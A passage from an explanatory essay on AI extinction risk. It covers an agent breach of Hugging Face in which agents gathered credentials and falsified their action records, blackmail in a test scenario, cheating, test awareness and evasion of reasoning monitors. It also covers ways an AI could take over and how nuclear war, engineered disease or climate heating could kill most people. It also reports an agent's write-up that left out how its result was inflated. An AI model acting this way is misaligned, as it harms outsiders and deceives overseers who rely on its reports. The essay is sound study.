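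OpenAI designed the test in the second row in response to the breach, and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on it without the usual safeguards. By August it was also training its models to stop when a task is impossible. The drop from 48% to zero is good evidence that developers can train away a fault once they have seen it, but much weaker evidence about faults they haven't seen. The two Google models are only loosely comparable, because Flash is a smaller, cheaper line and another Gemini 4 model, Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of Gray Swan's runs.

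Even a low rate of misbehavior can be too high when many agents are running. If 0.8% of 10,000 agents misbehave, that is 80 agents, which may be able to recruit others. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents when the breach began, and a single agent's request for help started the main message board. AISI adds that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even if its rate stays the same.

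Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes all these rates harder to interpret. In a follow-up to the blackmail scenario, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. A newer model could therefore score better just by being better at spotting tests.

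Suspicion can distort results in other ways too. Forkast describes a test that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, ran to check whether models deliberately underperform. The model guessed the test's purpose and acted on that guess, but in about 70% of these samples the guess was completely wrong. If AISI's agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, suspicion may have made it behave worse.

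Researchers can sometimes detect such thoughts by reading a model's written reasoning, and they reconstructed the breach the same way. This method may soon stop working. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, though most of the tests instructed it to do so. Overall, it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three readings of the evidence

Some people see these results as early signs of the danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky predicted. The breach resembles that danger in some respects. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them that aim, but the theory of instrumental convergence predicts it. Agents also researched how to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain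 small, successful trials of this.

Others think the agents were too eager to complete their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and it classified 97 as interested in the scorer. The falsified records were also meant for the scorer, and agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. That is evidence against a general drive for self-preservation, but agents might still preserve themselves as a means to a goal, since one that thinks its task is hopeless has little reason to keep itself running.

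If the second reading is right, the agents did not secretly want power, and developers may be able to solve much of the problem by rewarding models for giving up. But an AI that is only trying to complete its task can still be dangerous, like Russell's superintelligence that gives everyone tumours. Safety depends on whether an AI will respect limits that its instructions don't spell out, and these agents often recognised the limit and crossed it.

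A third group blames the tests. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to believe that the apes could talk, relied on striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of AI, including describing a model's output in words like "wants" and "schemes" when a simpler explanation would do. They conclude that the evidence so far was poor, but don't claim that AI will never scheme.

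Their criticism fits the blackmail study well, since Anthropic wrote the affair and the shutdown into the story and left the model few other options. It fits the breach less well, because nobody scripted the agents' attack on Hugging Face and the harm was real. Still, OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and left the safeguards off, so we can't infer much from the breach about how often ordinary users' agents would do something similar.

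The three readings lead to different predictions, and some of the evidence already counts against each of them.

- If the agents were plotting against people, they should have worked hard to hide from them. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of this, although they warn that good concealment would be hard to detect.
- If impossible tasks and excess zeal were the whole explanation, agents that could succeed honestly should have stayed within bounds. AISI saw an agent target outsiders even in runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended.
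- If models misbehave only because they recognise a contrived story and play along, they should behave better when they think the situation is real. Claude Opus 4 did the opposite.

Excess zeal explains more of the behavior in these tests and incidents than plotting does, though the term seems to me too weak for an AI system inventing people to deceive a stranger.

### Can the extinction argument fail a test?

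The founders of Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI agents, think the argument for extinction risk from AI can't really be tested against evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on analogies and make hardly any predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told TechCrunch in 2025 that AGI itself is too poorly defined for rigorous scientific evaluation.

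Khlaaf is right about the term "AGI", but an AI that could override everyone who tried to stop it would be dangerous whether or not it counted as AGI. Researchers can test for some of the abilities it would need.

The complaint by Barnett and colleagues is harder to answer, but up to a point pessimists can rationally give bad behaviour more weight than good. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on course for disaster. They put the chance of a serious breach in any given year at 10% if it is and 2% if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a breach should raise their estimate from 10% to about 36%, while a year without one should lower it only to about 9.3%. But ten years in a row without a breach should lower it to about 4.5%. A pessimist whose estimate would rise after a breach has to lower it, at least slightly, after a year without one.

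Current AI systems are often caught misbehaving, so their behaviour is some evidence of what training instils. If Yudkowsky is right that a sufficiently capable AI would look well behaved whatever its goals, that AI's good behaviour would not be evidence either way. The pessimists' case should weaken if models do better over a long period in tests they can't recognise as tests, or if researchers find a way to read a model's goals directly and see that they are the intended ones.

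Optimists also need to say what would change their minds. Someone who expects ordinary training to produce AI that respects human limits should have been surprised when hundreds of agents knowingly joined an attack on another company. If they blame the attack entirely on missing safeguards, they should predict that such incidents will become rare as companies add safeguards, even as the agents become more capable. The fall in OpenAI's and Gray Swan's figures supports that prediction so far, but another breach on the same scale with the safeguards on would be strong evidence against it.

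Neither side's predictions cover extinction. The breach is some evidence that a capable AI will pursue a goal against its developers' wishes, which is the first step in the chain, but it is almost no evidence that such an AI would kill people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Published in February 2026, five months before the breach, the report judged that current systems lacked the abilities this would take but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The breach was not a loss of control by this definition, because Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and OpenAI later locked away the research model. But OpenAI now says that the abilities of today's models make "loss-of-control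 incidents" possible, and the company took eleven days to notice the breach.

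## How AI could come to overpower humanity, suddenly or gradually

Hugging Face and OpenAI were still able to stop the agents in July. The second step in the chain would require an AI so powerful that nobody could stop it. Researchers describe two ways this could happen. In one, AI takes over AI research, progress speeds up, and within months or a few years some system is far ahead of everyone who might resist it. In the other, people gradually hand over work and decisions until they can no longer take them back.

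### The sudden route

The sudden route begins in an AI company that lets agents do more and more of its research. Agents work day and night, and the company can run as many copies as its computers allow. That could start the loop Christiano describes, in which better AI finds better ways to train AI. People call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term in two senses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for AI that designs and builds its own successor without human involvement, which nobody has achieved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI, and that has already begun.

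The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a given length matters. If one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and AI's abilities double every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If abilities double every month, it is 64 times as capable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take complete control of the world.

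At first that advantage would belong to the company, or to a government that took the company over. If the AI did what its owners told it, the result could be a human dictatorship. An AI takeover also requires the AI to have its own aims and act on them. An AI that does a company's research is well placed to do so because it has legitimate access to the code and the computers. It also helps to train its successor, so it could try to pass its goals on. It could copy itself to machines outside the company, earn or steal money, and behave well until nobody could stop it. Thousands of copies of one model could also take over by acting together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did although nobody had asked them to cooperate.

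### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI makes research faster, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research go twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third less than seven. But if each takes 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, even though AI is doing all the research.

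| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 37 |
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 2.5 times | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 | 98 |
| 1.5 times, but AI cannot speed up part of it | 12 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 57 |

In the last row, two of the first 12 months are spent on something that smarter AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed number of computers. This waiting time grows by half with each doubling, so progress speeds up for a while and then slows down. By the fifth doubling, about three-quarters of the time is spent waiting. Buying more computers would shorten the wait, but only as fast as manufacturers can make the chips and power companies can supply the electricity.

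The pattern in the first row can't continue forever either, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 48 months. So everyone in the dispute can accept that the loop will eventually weaken, but they disagree about how capable AI will be by then.

Nobody has measured these numbers for AI research as a whole, but METR has tried to for one small problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% now costs about $2,500 in human labour, most of it spent on ideas that fail. It then had six AI models continue from an already highly optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best model, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. Even that model was better value than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. The models have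 since improved, but the pattern matches the third row of the table, where gains become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them.

### What the loop has done so far

METR found quite different evidence inside Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. In findings published on 5 November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that growth in the computation used to train models did not explain this, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress in the next 12 months, though METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

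METR warned that the speedup may apply only to well-specified tasks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, partly to avoid giving rivals a road map, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Ruling out training compute as the cause doesn't fully answer them, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

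Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That seems inconsistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But both figures could be right if AI makes about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster. Even infinitely fast AI on that 55% would then raise the total speedup only from 2 to 2.2, so any large further acceleration would have to come from AI taking over the other 45%.

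METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It tracks the kind of work AI already does well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If that continued, time horizons would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in just under two years.

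The same update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from real work are lower too. OpenAI found that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. It warns that some of this improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over. The October figures put the agents' time horizon at perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Much of the gap may come from how METR measures task length, since an expert who knows a codebase can be up to ten times as fast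 as the generally skilled programmers METR timed. But Naam finds a larger gap when agents must succeed 80% of the time. At OpenAI they can do so only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after his adjustments, and at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. He estimates that benchmarks overstate these figures by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

A company could automate every one of these short tasks and still need people to decide what to investigate. The research group Epoch AI therefore tested whether models could invent a training method on their own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to try to beat a strong existing method for further training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recently published human method that neither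 model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the result, but Sol's write-up did not mention it. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still didn't match its result. Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far, but says today's models do far better than those of a year ago.

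A separate study gave agents six days and $3,000 to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but kept pursuing ideas that weren't working. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. They weren't neutral, since they had their own answers to the same questions, but the agents' automated reviewer never accepted a draft of either paper.

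AI has therefore sped up the parts of research where a computer can check the answer much more than it has sped up choosing what to try. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the same division in benchmarks, with the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. The last row of the table therefore best describes AI research at present, but this may change. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), researchers who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

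Misleading write-ups could force a company to check everything its agents report. Checking then becomes a bottleneck, and a company in a race will be tempted to do less of it. Checking less would speed up the loop, but it would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to influence its successor unnoticed.

### When AI might do all of it

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that the company's research will be nearly fully automated, plausibly by the end of 2027. OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September 2026 and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

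The experts and superforecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect AGI much later. The survey defined AGI as commercially available AI that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top 10%, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

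These forecasts are for different events. AI could automate all of AI research before it can replace every lawyer and accountant. But someone who expects an automated AI researcher in 2028 and AGI only in 2050 must think the feedback loop is weak, because otherwise the automated researchers would build AGI long before then. The panel's forecasts have also been too slow on at least one measure. In April and May, its median expert predicted that the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

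### What could hold AI back

Lambert calls his alternative to runaway progress "lossy self-improvement". In Interconnects, he describes recursive self-improvement as using more computing power to find the recipe for a model, where companies used to put it into the training itself. He agrees that this helps, but expects a much smaller benefit than people at the leading companies do. People still have to allocate computers and set priorities, and he has not seen efficiency gains compound in a way that would make models drastically smaller and cheaper. He also suspects that researchers who were right about AI early on have become too confident in their next prediction.

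Lambert wrote this in September. METR has found that the pace doubled, which is some evidence against him, but a single doubling could also come from a loop that soon fades. A reader replied that the attack on Hugging Face showed a serious risk of losing control even without recursive self-improvement. That is a fair point about accidents, but an AI would have to be far more capable than the agents in that attack to override every government.

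In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand proof of safety. They also distinguish an AI's capabilities from its power. In their view, a hospital or an army won't give important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable in less important ones, and an AI that followed orders so literally that it caused disasters would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. They argue that audits, limits on access and human control over critical systems can keep even a very capable AI from becoming powerful.

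Their account of slow adoption is persuasive about hospitals, but AI companies adopt AI much faster. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The loop can run inside a few companies before the rest of the economy has adapted. An AI can also take access that people haven't granted, as the agents at Hugging Face did. And if an AI behaved well only while it lacked power, its record of reliability would wrongly reassure people. So their argument does little to rule out a very capable AI with bad goals, but it makes a much stronger case that such an AI would find it hard to turn ability into power.

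Until robots can do the work that keeps it running, an AI that overpowers humanity still needs a large part of humanity to cooperate. Its chips wear out, and although software can copy itself in minutes, a chip factory takes years to build. Its electricity comes from power stations that people maintain, and these people depend in turn on mines, roads and farms.

An AI might get that cooperation. If it had money, it could hire people who never learned whom they were working for, and if it had broken into enough systems, it could threaten to shut those systems down. Small groups of people have ruled large countries in much the same way, by controlling a few institutions while everyone else kept working. But people can refuse. When AISI's agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, the maintainer still said no. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive, though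 nobody knows by how much. The need for human labour is therefore a weak reason to think AI could not take control this decade, and a better reason to think it would not kill most people immediately after taking control.

### The gradual route

AI could also overpower humanity gradually, as people adopt it, and slow adoption would not protect against this. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, emigrate or refuse to shoot. People also have influence through voting and consumer choice, but the need for their cooperation helps keep those rights effective.

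AI could remove that need without any AI plotting to do so. A company might replace staff with AI because its competitors have. A ministry might let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better, and later stop reading them closely. As wages shrink, governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to workers. Culture may change too, as AI writes more of what people read and people turn to it more for company. Kulveit and colleagues stress that these changes reinforce one another. Those who profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and opinion, and the new laws then allow more automation.

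People could lose most of their influence without becoming poor. If output grew tenfold while the share that goes to wages fell from 60% to 5%, total wages would fall only slightly, from 60 to 50 on a scale where the original output was 100. But those wages would buy only a twentieth of what the economy produced, so workers' preferences would hardly affect what it produced unless they also owned shares or received public money.

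This first step differs from the one in the chain. Every AI might do exactly what its owner asks, and the combined actions of competing companies and states could still conflict with human needs. Aligning each AI with its user would therefore not be enough, though it would help by at least giving people honest advisers.

However, people who aren't needed can still have power. Governments court pensioners, who do no paid work, and shareholders can live off companies they never visit. Owners could likewise keep control of their AI, and voters could tax it. States that live on oil offer a partial test. Many of them are undemocratic, as one would expect if rulers listen only to people whose taxes they need. Norway is an exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers. No country's institutions have yet been tested in the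 situation the gradual route would create, where almost nobody's work is needed.

A gradual loss of control also leaves people more time to notice and respond. A country could require human officials to make certain decisions, or give every citizen a share in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such measures will come about by themselves, since a country that limits automation may fall behind one that doesn't, and each step toward automation benefits somebody. They describe how people could lose control, but they don't establish how likely this is. Early signs are hard to interpret. In an internal survey, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. But the question was hypothetical, and the same report describes people as central to the company's research.

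Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk comes from a sudden, overwhelming event, typically the arrival of an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure software, mass surveillance and economic disruption. A society could survive each of these alone, but together they weaken it until a shock it could once have absorbed, such as an attack on its power grids, causes a collapse it can't recover from. Harm that AI already does could therefore contribute to existential risk.

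Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment overlap but can end differently. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, may leave a world that works very well but is not under human control, while Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends with a world that stops working. Her scenario can also happen with AI much weaker than a superintelligence, since ordinary failures and human attackers cause much of the damage.

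### From lost control to mass death

In a sudden takeover, humanity would first lose control. Few people might die if the AI took over by stealth, or very many if governments fought back with full force. For most people to die afterwards, the AI would need the means and a reason to kill, the last two steps in the chain. It would also have to be able to operate without human workers, or not care whether it survived without them.

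If AI takes over gradually, people lose control but still have food and electricity, and they could live that way for centuries. Mass death would require something more. Wages might fall below the cost of food while neither the state nor the owners of AI made up the difference. States run largely by AI might go to war, with fewer people able to refuse orders. Or AI systems might put farmland to more profitable uses, with no human institution left to stop them. The kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes could lead to mass death more directly, because people in cities depend on power, transport and clean water and would start to die soon after these failed. But to kill more than half of humanity, the failure would have to be nearly worldwide and last for months.

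The forecasts' time limits also fit a sudden takeover better than a gradual one. A sudden takeover could happen within Hubinger's ten-year window, but that is hardly enough time for economies and states to stop needing people and then let them die. If most of humanity died over several decades, the deaths might never meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of a tenth of the population within five years.

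A gradual handover could also be followed by a sudden takeover. If companies and armies spend twenty years handing factories, power stations and weapons to AI, a system that then turned against people would not have to build them or persuade anyone to run them. It would also have no practical reason to keep human workers alive.

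## By what physical means most people could die

An AI that set out to kill most people would need something that kills on that scale, and so would a person who used AI for the purpose. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

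Vermeer and two colleagues asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try to. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate, and counted only the death of every human being as success, so an AI that killed seven billion people would have failed by their standard.

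### Nuclear war

Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. People live in too many places to target, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

The survivors could still be a minority. Smoke from burning cities might block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites estimates that over 2 billion of the 8.3 billion people alive (about a quarter) could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion (about 60%) after one between the United States and Russia. By these estimates, the regional war would easily pass the threshold for a global catastrophe,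 and the larger one would kill most people with weapons that already exist.

Another team of modellers expects less soot and a less severe outcome. Nobody has data from a real nuclear winter. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of what people could eat in one, lists many unknowns, including how many cities would burn, how much soot would rise high enough to stay there, and how well trade and industry would hold up. Five billion deaths is therefore a possible result of such a war, but not a firm forecast.

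RAND's conclusion also applies only to present arsenals. The world had over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI made the world's industry many times larger, states could enlarge their arsenals by a similar factor. An online essay, *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, reached the same conclusion as RAND, but its author agreed with a reader that it holds only for today's weapons.

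An AI would also have to get the weapons used. RAND considered three ways this could happen: a government gives AI a part in its nuclear decisions, an AI deceives the people who make those decisions, or an AI breaks into the control systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the researchers thought strict safeguards rule this out "at present", but that this could change if AI becomes part of the decision chain or gains unauthorised access.

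Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, makes a similar point about access in a CNN story carried by Scripps News. Nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", meaning no network connects them to the public internet. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got in only because somebody used a USB drive. The air gap is a good reason to doubt that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could launch a missile. But a person could carry software across it, as happened with Stuxnet, and an AI that tricked officials into believing an attack was coming wouldn't need access to the launch systems.

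Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, told CNN that very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI increases the risk of nuclear war but says the danger comes from the weapons themselves. If he is right, cutting the number of warheads would make people safer whatever happens with AI. Vermeer also recommends reducing the number of warheads.

### Engineered disease

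The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so a pandemic that killed 10% of humanity would be proportionally at least twice as deadly. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, though over many decades. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, because the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it reached.

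People could make a disease worse than any that has occurred naturally. Vermeer's team judged that an engineered disease could probably approach 100% lethality and that AI could help it spread worldwide. They saw the main obstacle as communities isolating themselves once they knew what was happening. According to passages from the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but could not rule it out. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite two conflicting assessments of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen. One calls it "extremely low", and the other, by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century.

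Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks AI researchers underestimate the practical work of making a pathogen. He told CNN that it involves many delicate steps and that one mistake can ruin the result. If a good design were enough, he says, inventing drugs would be easy. He adds that designs for chemical weapons have long been public, but they are rare because laws, police and controls on supplies work.

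Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Soares suggests it could use an automated laboratory instead. Either way, the physical work would still require trial and error, which takes time and leaves traces. Xing's argument is strongest for an amateur with a chatbot. It is weaker for an organisation with good laboratories and staff, since several states have run large biological weapons programmes, and weaker still for an AI that already controlled a government and could stop the inspections.

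RAND has since studied how physical protective measures could help people through a severe pandemic before a vaccine is ready. Such measures could determine whether a disease kills a tenth of humanity or most of it.

### Deliberate heating of the climate

Vermeer's team concluded that AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team calculated that a mass of these gases smaller than the world's yearly plastic production would leave no habitable place on Earth.

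Despite its sceptical reputation, the RAND study called heating the planet with mass-produced chemicals "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis. But RAND could not say what AI would contribute, since people with the same factories could do the same thing. Anyone who tried would have to hide chemical production on an enormous scale from international monitoring. The heating would also be slower than a war or a pandemic, so it fits poorly with a warning about the next ten years. Failed harvests could kill a tenth of humanity, and later most of it, long before the whole planet became uninhabitable.

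### What scattered survivors change

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people might be enough to revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 830,000 people alive. It would have to kill 99.9999% to leave only about 8,000.

Reach matters even more than deadliness. Suppose a disease kills 99.99% of the people it infects but never reaches 1% of the population, because they live on remote islands or in countries that closed their borders in time. Then about 84 million people survive, a hundred times as many as if it had reached everyone. People in some places could also survive a nuclear winter. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand might feed itself if all its trade ended.

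Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs its own argument. Someone who has shown that AI could cause a terrible disaster still has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. RAND's researchers similarly think that, in their three scenarios, extinction is not plausible unless somebody intends it, and that it would be very hard to achieve even then.

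An attacker could combine methods, though. RAND notes that a pathogen would not have to be over 99% lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the places where people survived. A small, scattered population would also be more vulnerable to natural disasters, so extinction might come long after the attack.

All of this concerns the last few per cent of humanity. It does almost nothing to protect the rest, who mostly live close together and depend on the same farms, ports and power stations. RAND's work addresses whether AI could kill everyone, so citing it does not rebut the claim that AI could kill most people.

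| Means | A tenth of humanity | Most people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with present arsenals | Possible even in a regional war | Possible in a war between the United States and Russia | Very unlikely |
| Engineered disease | Possible, but at least twice the share that died in 1918 | Possible in principle, with no precedent worldwide | RAND could not rule it out |
| Deliberate heating | Possible through failed harvests | Possible, but slow | Possible if nobody stopped it in time |

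### Misuse and war without a takeover

People could use any of these means without an AI with its own aims. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort stories of how nearly everyone could die by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, another institution, an individual, or the AI itself. Only the last group requires an AI that intends harm. Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely any of the stories is.

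Stuart Russell told AFP, in an interview carried by Prothom Alo, that his existential fears do not concern current systems. He expects misuse, such as a terrorist attack that AI makes possible, to be a greater risk than AI takeover for the next year or two. He is probably right, but the risk from misuse could still be small. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with near-apocalyptic beliefs, tried to make a weapon from anthrax and attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, killing just over a dozen people. AI would have to improve such a group's abilities enormously before the group could kill 830 million people.

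Some evidence suggests that people are trying to use AI for dangerous biology. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked a request for help with research that might have made a virus more harmful, though the same work could have helped develop vaccines. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, some researchers also tried to evade the safeguards or hide the purpose of their work. RAND found in 2025 that turning a chatbot's knowledge into a working weapon still takes expertise and laboratory skill. People who have both usually have reasons to hold back. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that even capable states avoid biological weapons because they could not protect themselves from them. That concern would carry little weight with a cult that wants everyone to die,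 but such groups are rare.

War could kill most people in fewer steps, because governments already have the weapons. *Military artificial intelligence as contributor to global catastrophic risk*, a book chapter, identifies six ways in which AI in or around nuclear forces, or directed against them, could make escalation more likely. One of Critch and Tsimerman's stories describes how escalation might work without nuclear weapons. Rival states let AI run huge fleets of drones and program the drones to respond whenever the other side crosses a certain line. One response crosses another line, which sets off a larger response, and leaders who try to stop the process look weak to their own citizens.

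Even a small AI-driven increase in the risk of nuclear war could matter. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.5% a year, and that faster, AI-assisted decisions raise it to 0.75%. The chance of war over ten years would then rise from 4.9% to about 7.3%, even if every AI system did as its owners wished, and such a war might kill five billion people. Nobody knows the real figures, and AI that helped officials recognise false alarms could lower the risk instead. But this route doesn't require superintelligence, a new weapon or a secret laboratory, so most of the practical objections to an AI takeover don't apply to it.

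### Means that nobody has listed

Soares thinks the debate about bombs and viruses misses the point. He told CNN he worries about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. Russell draws an analogy with chimpanzees, which could not explain how humans might wipe them out. They cannot begin to comprehend a nuclear weapon, he told NDTV in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*.

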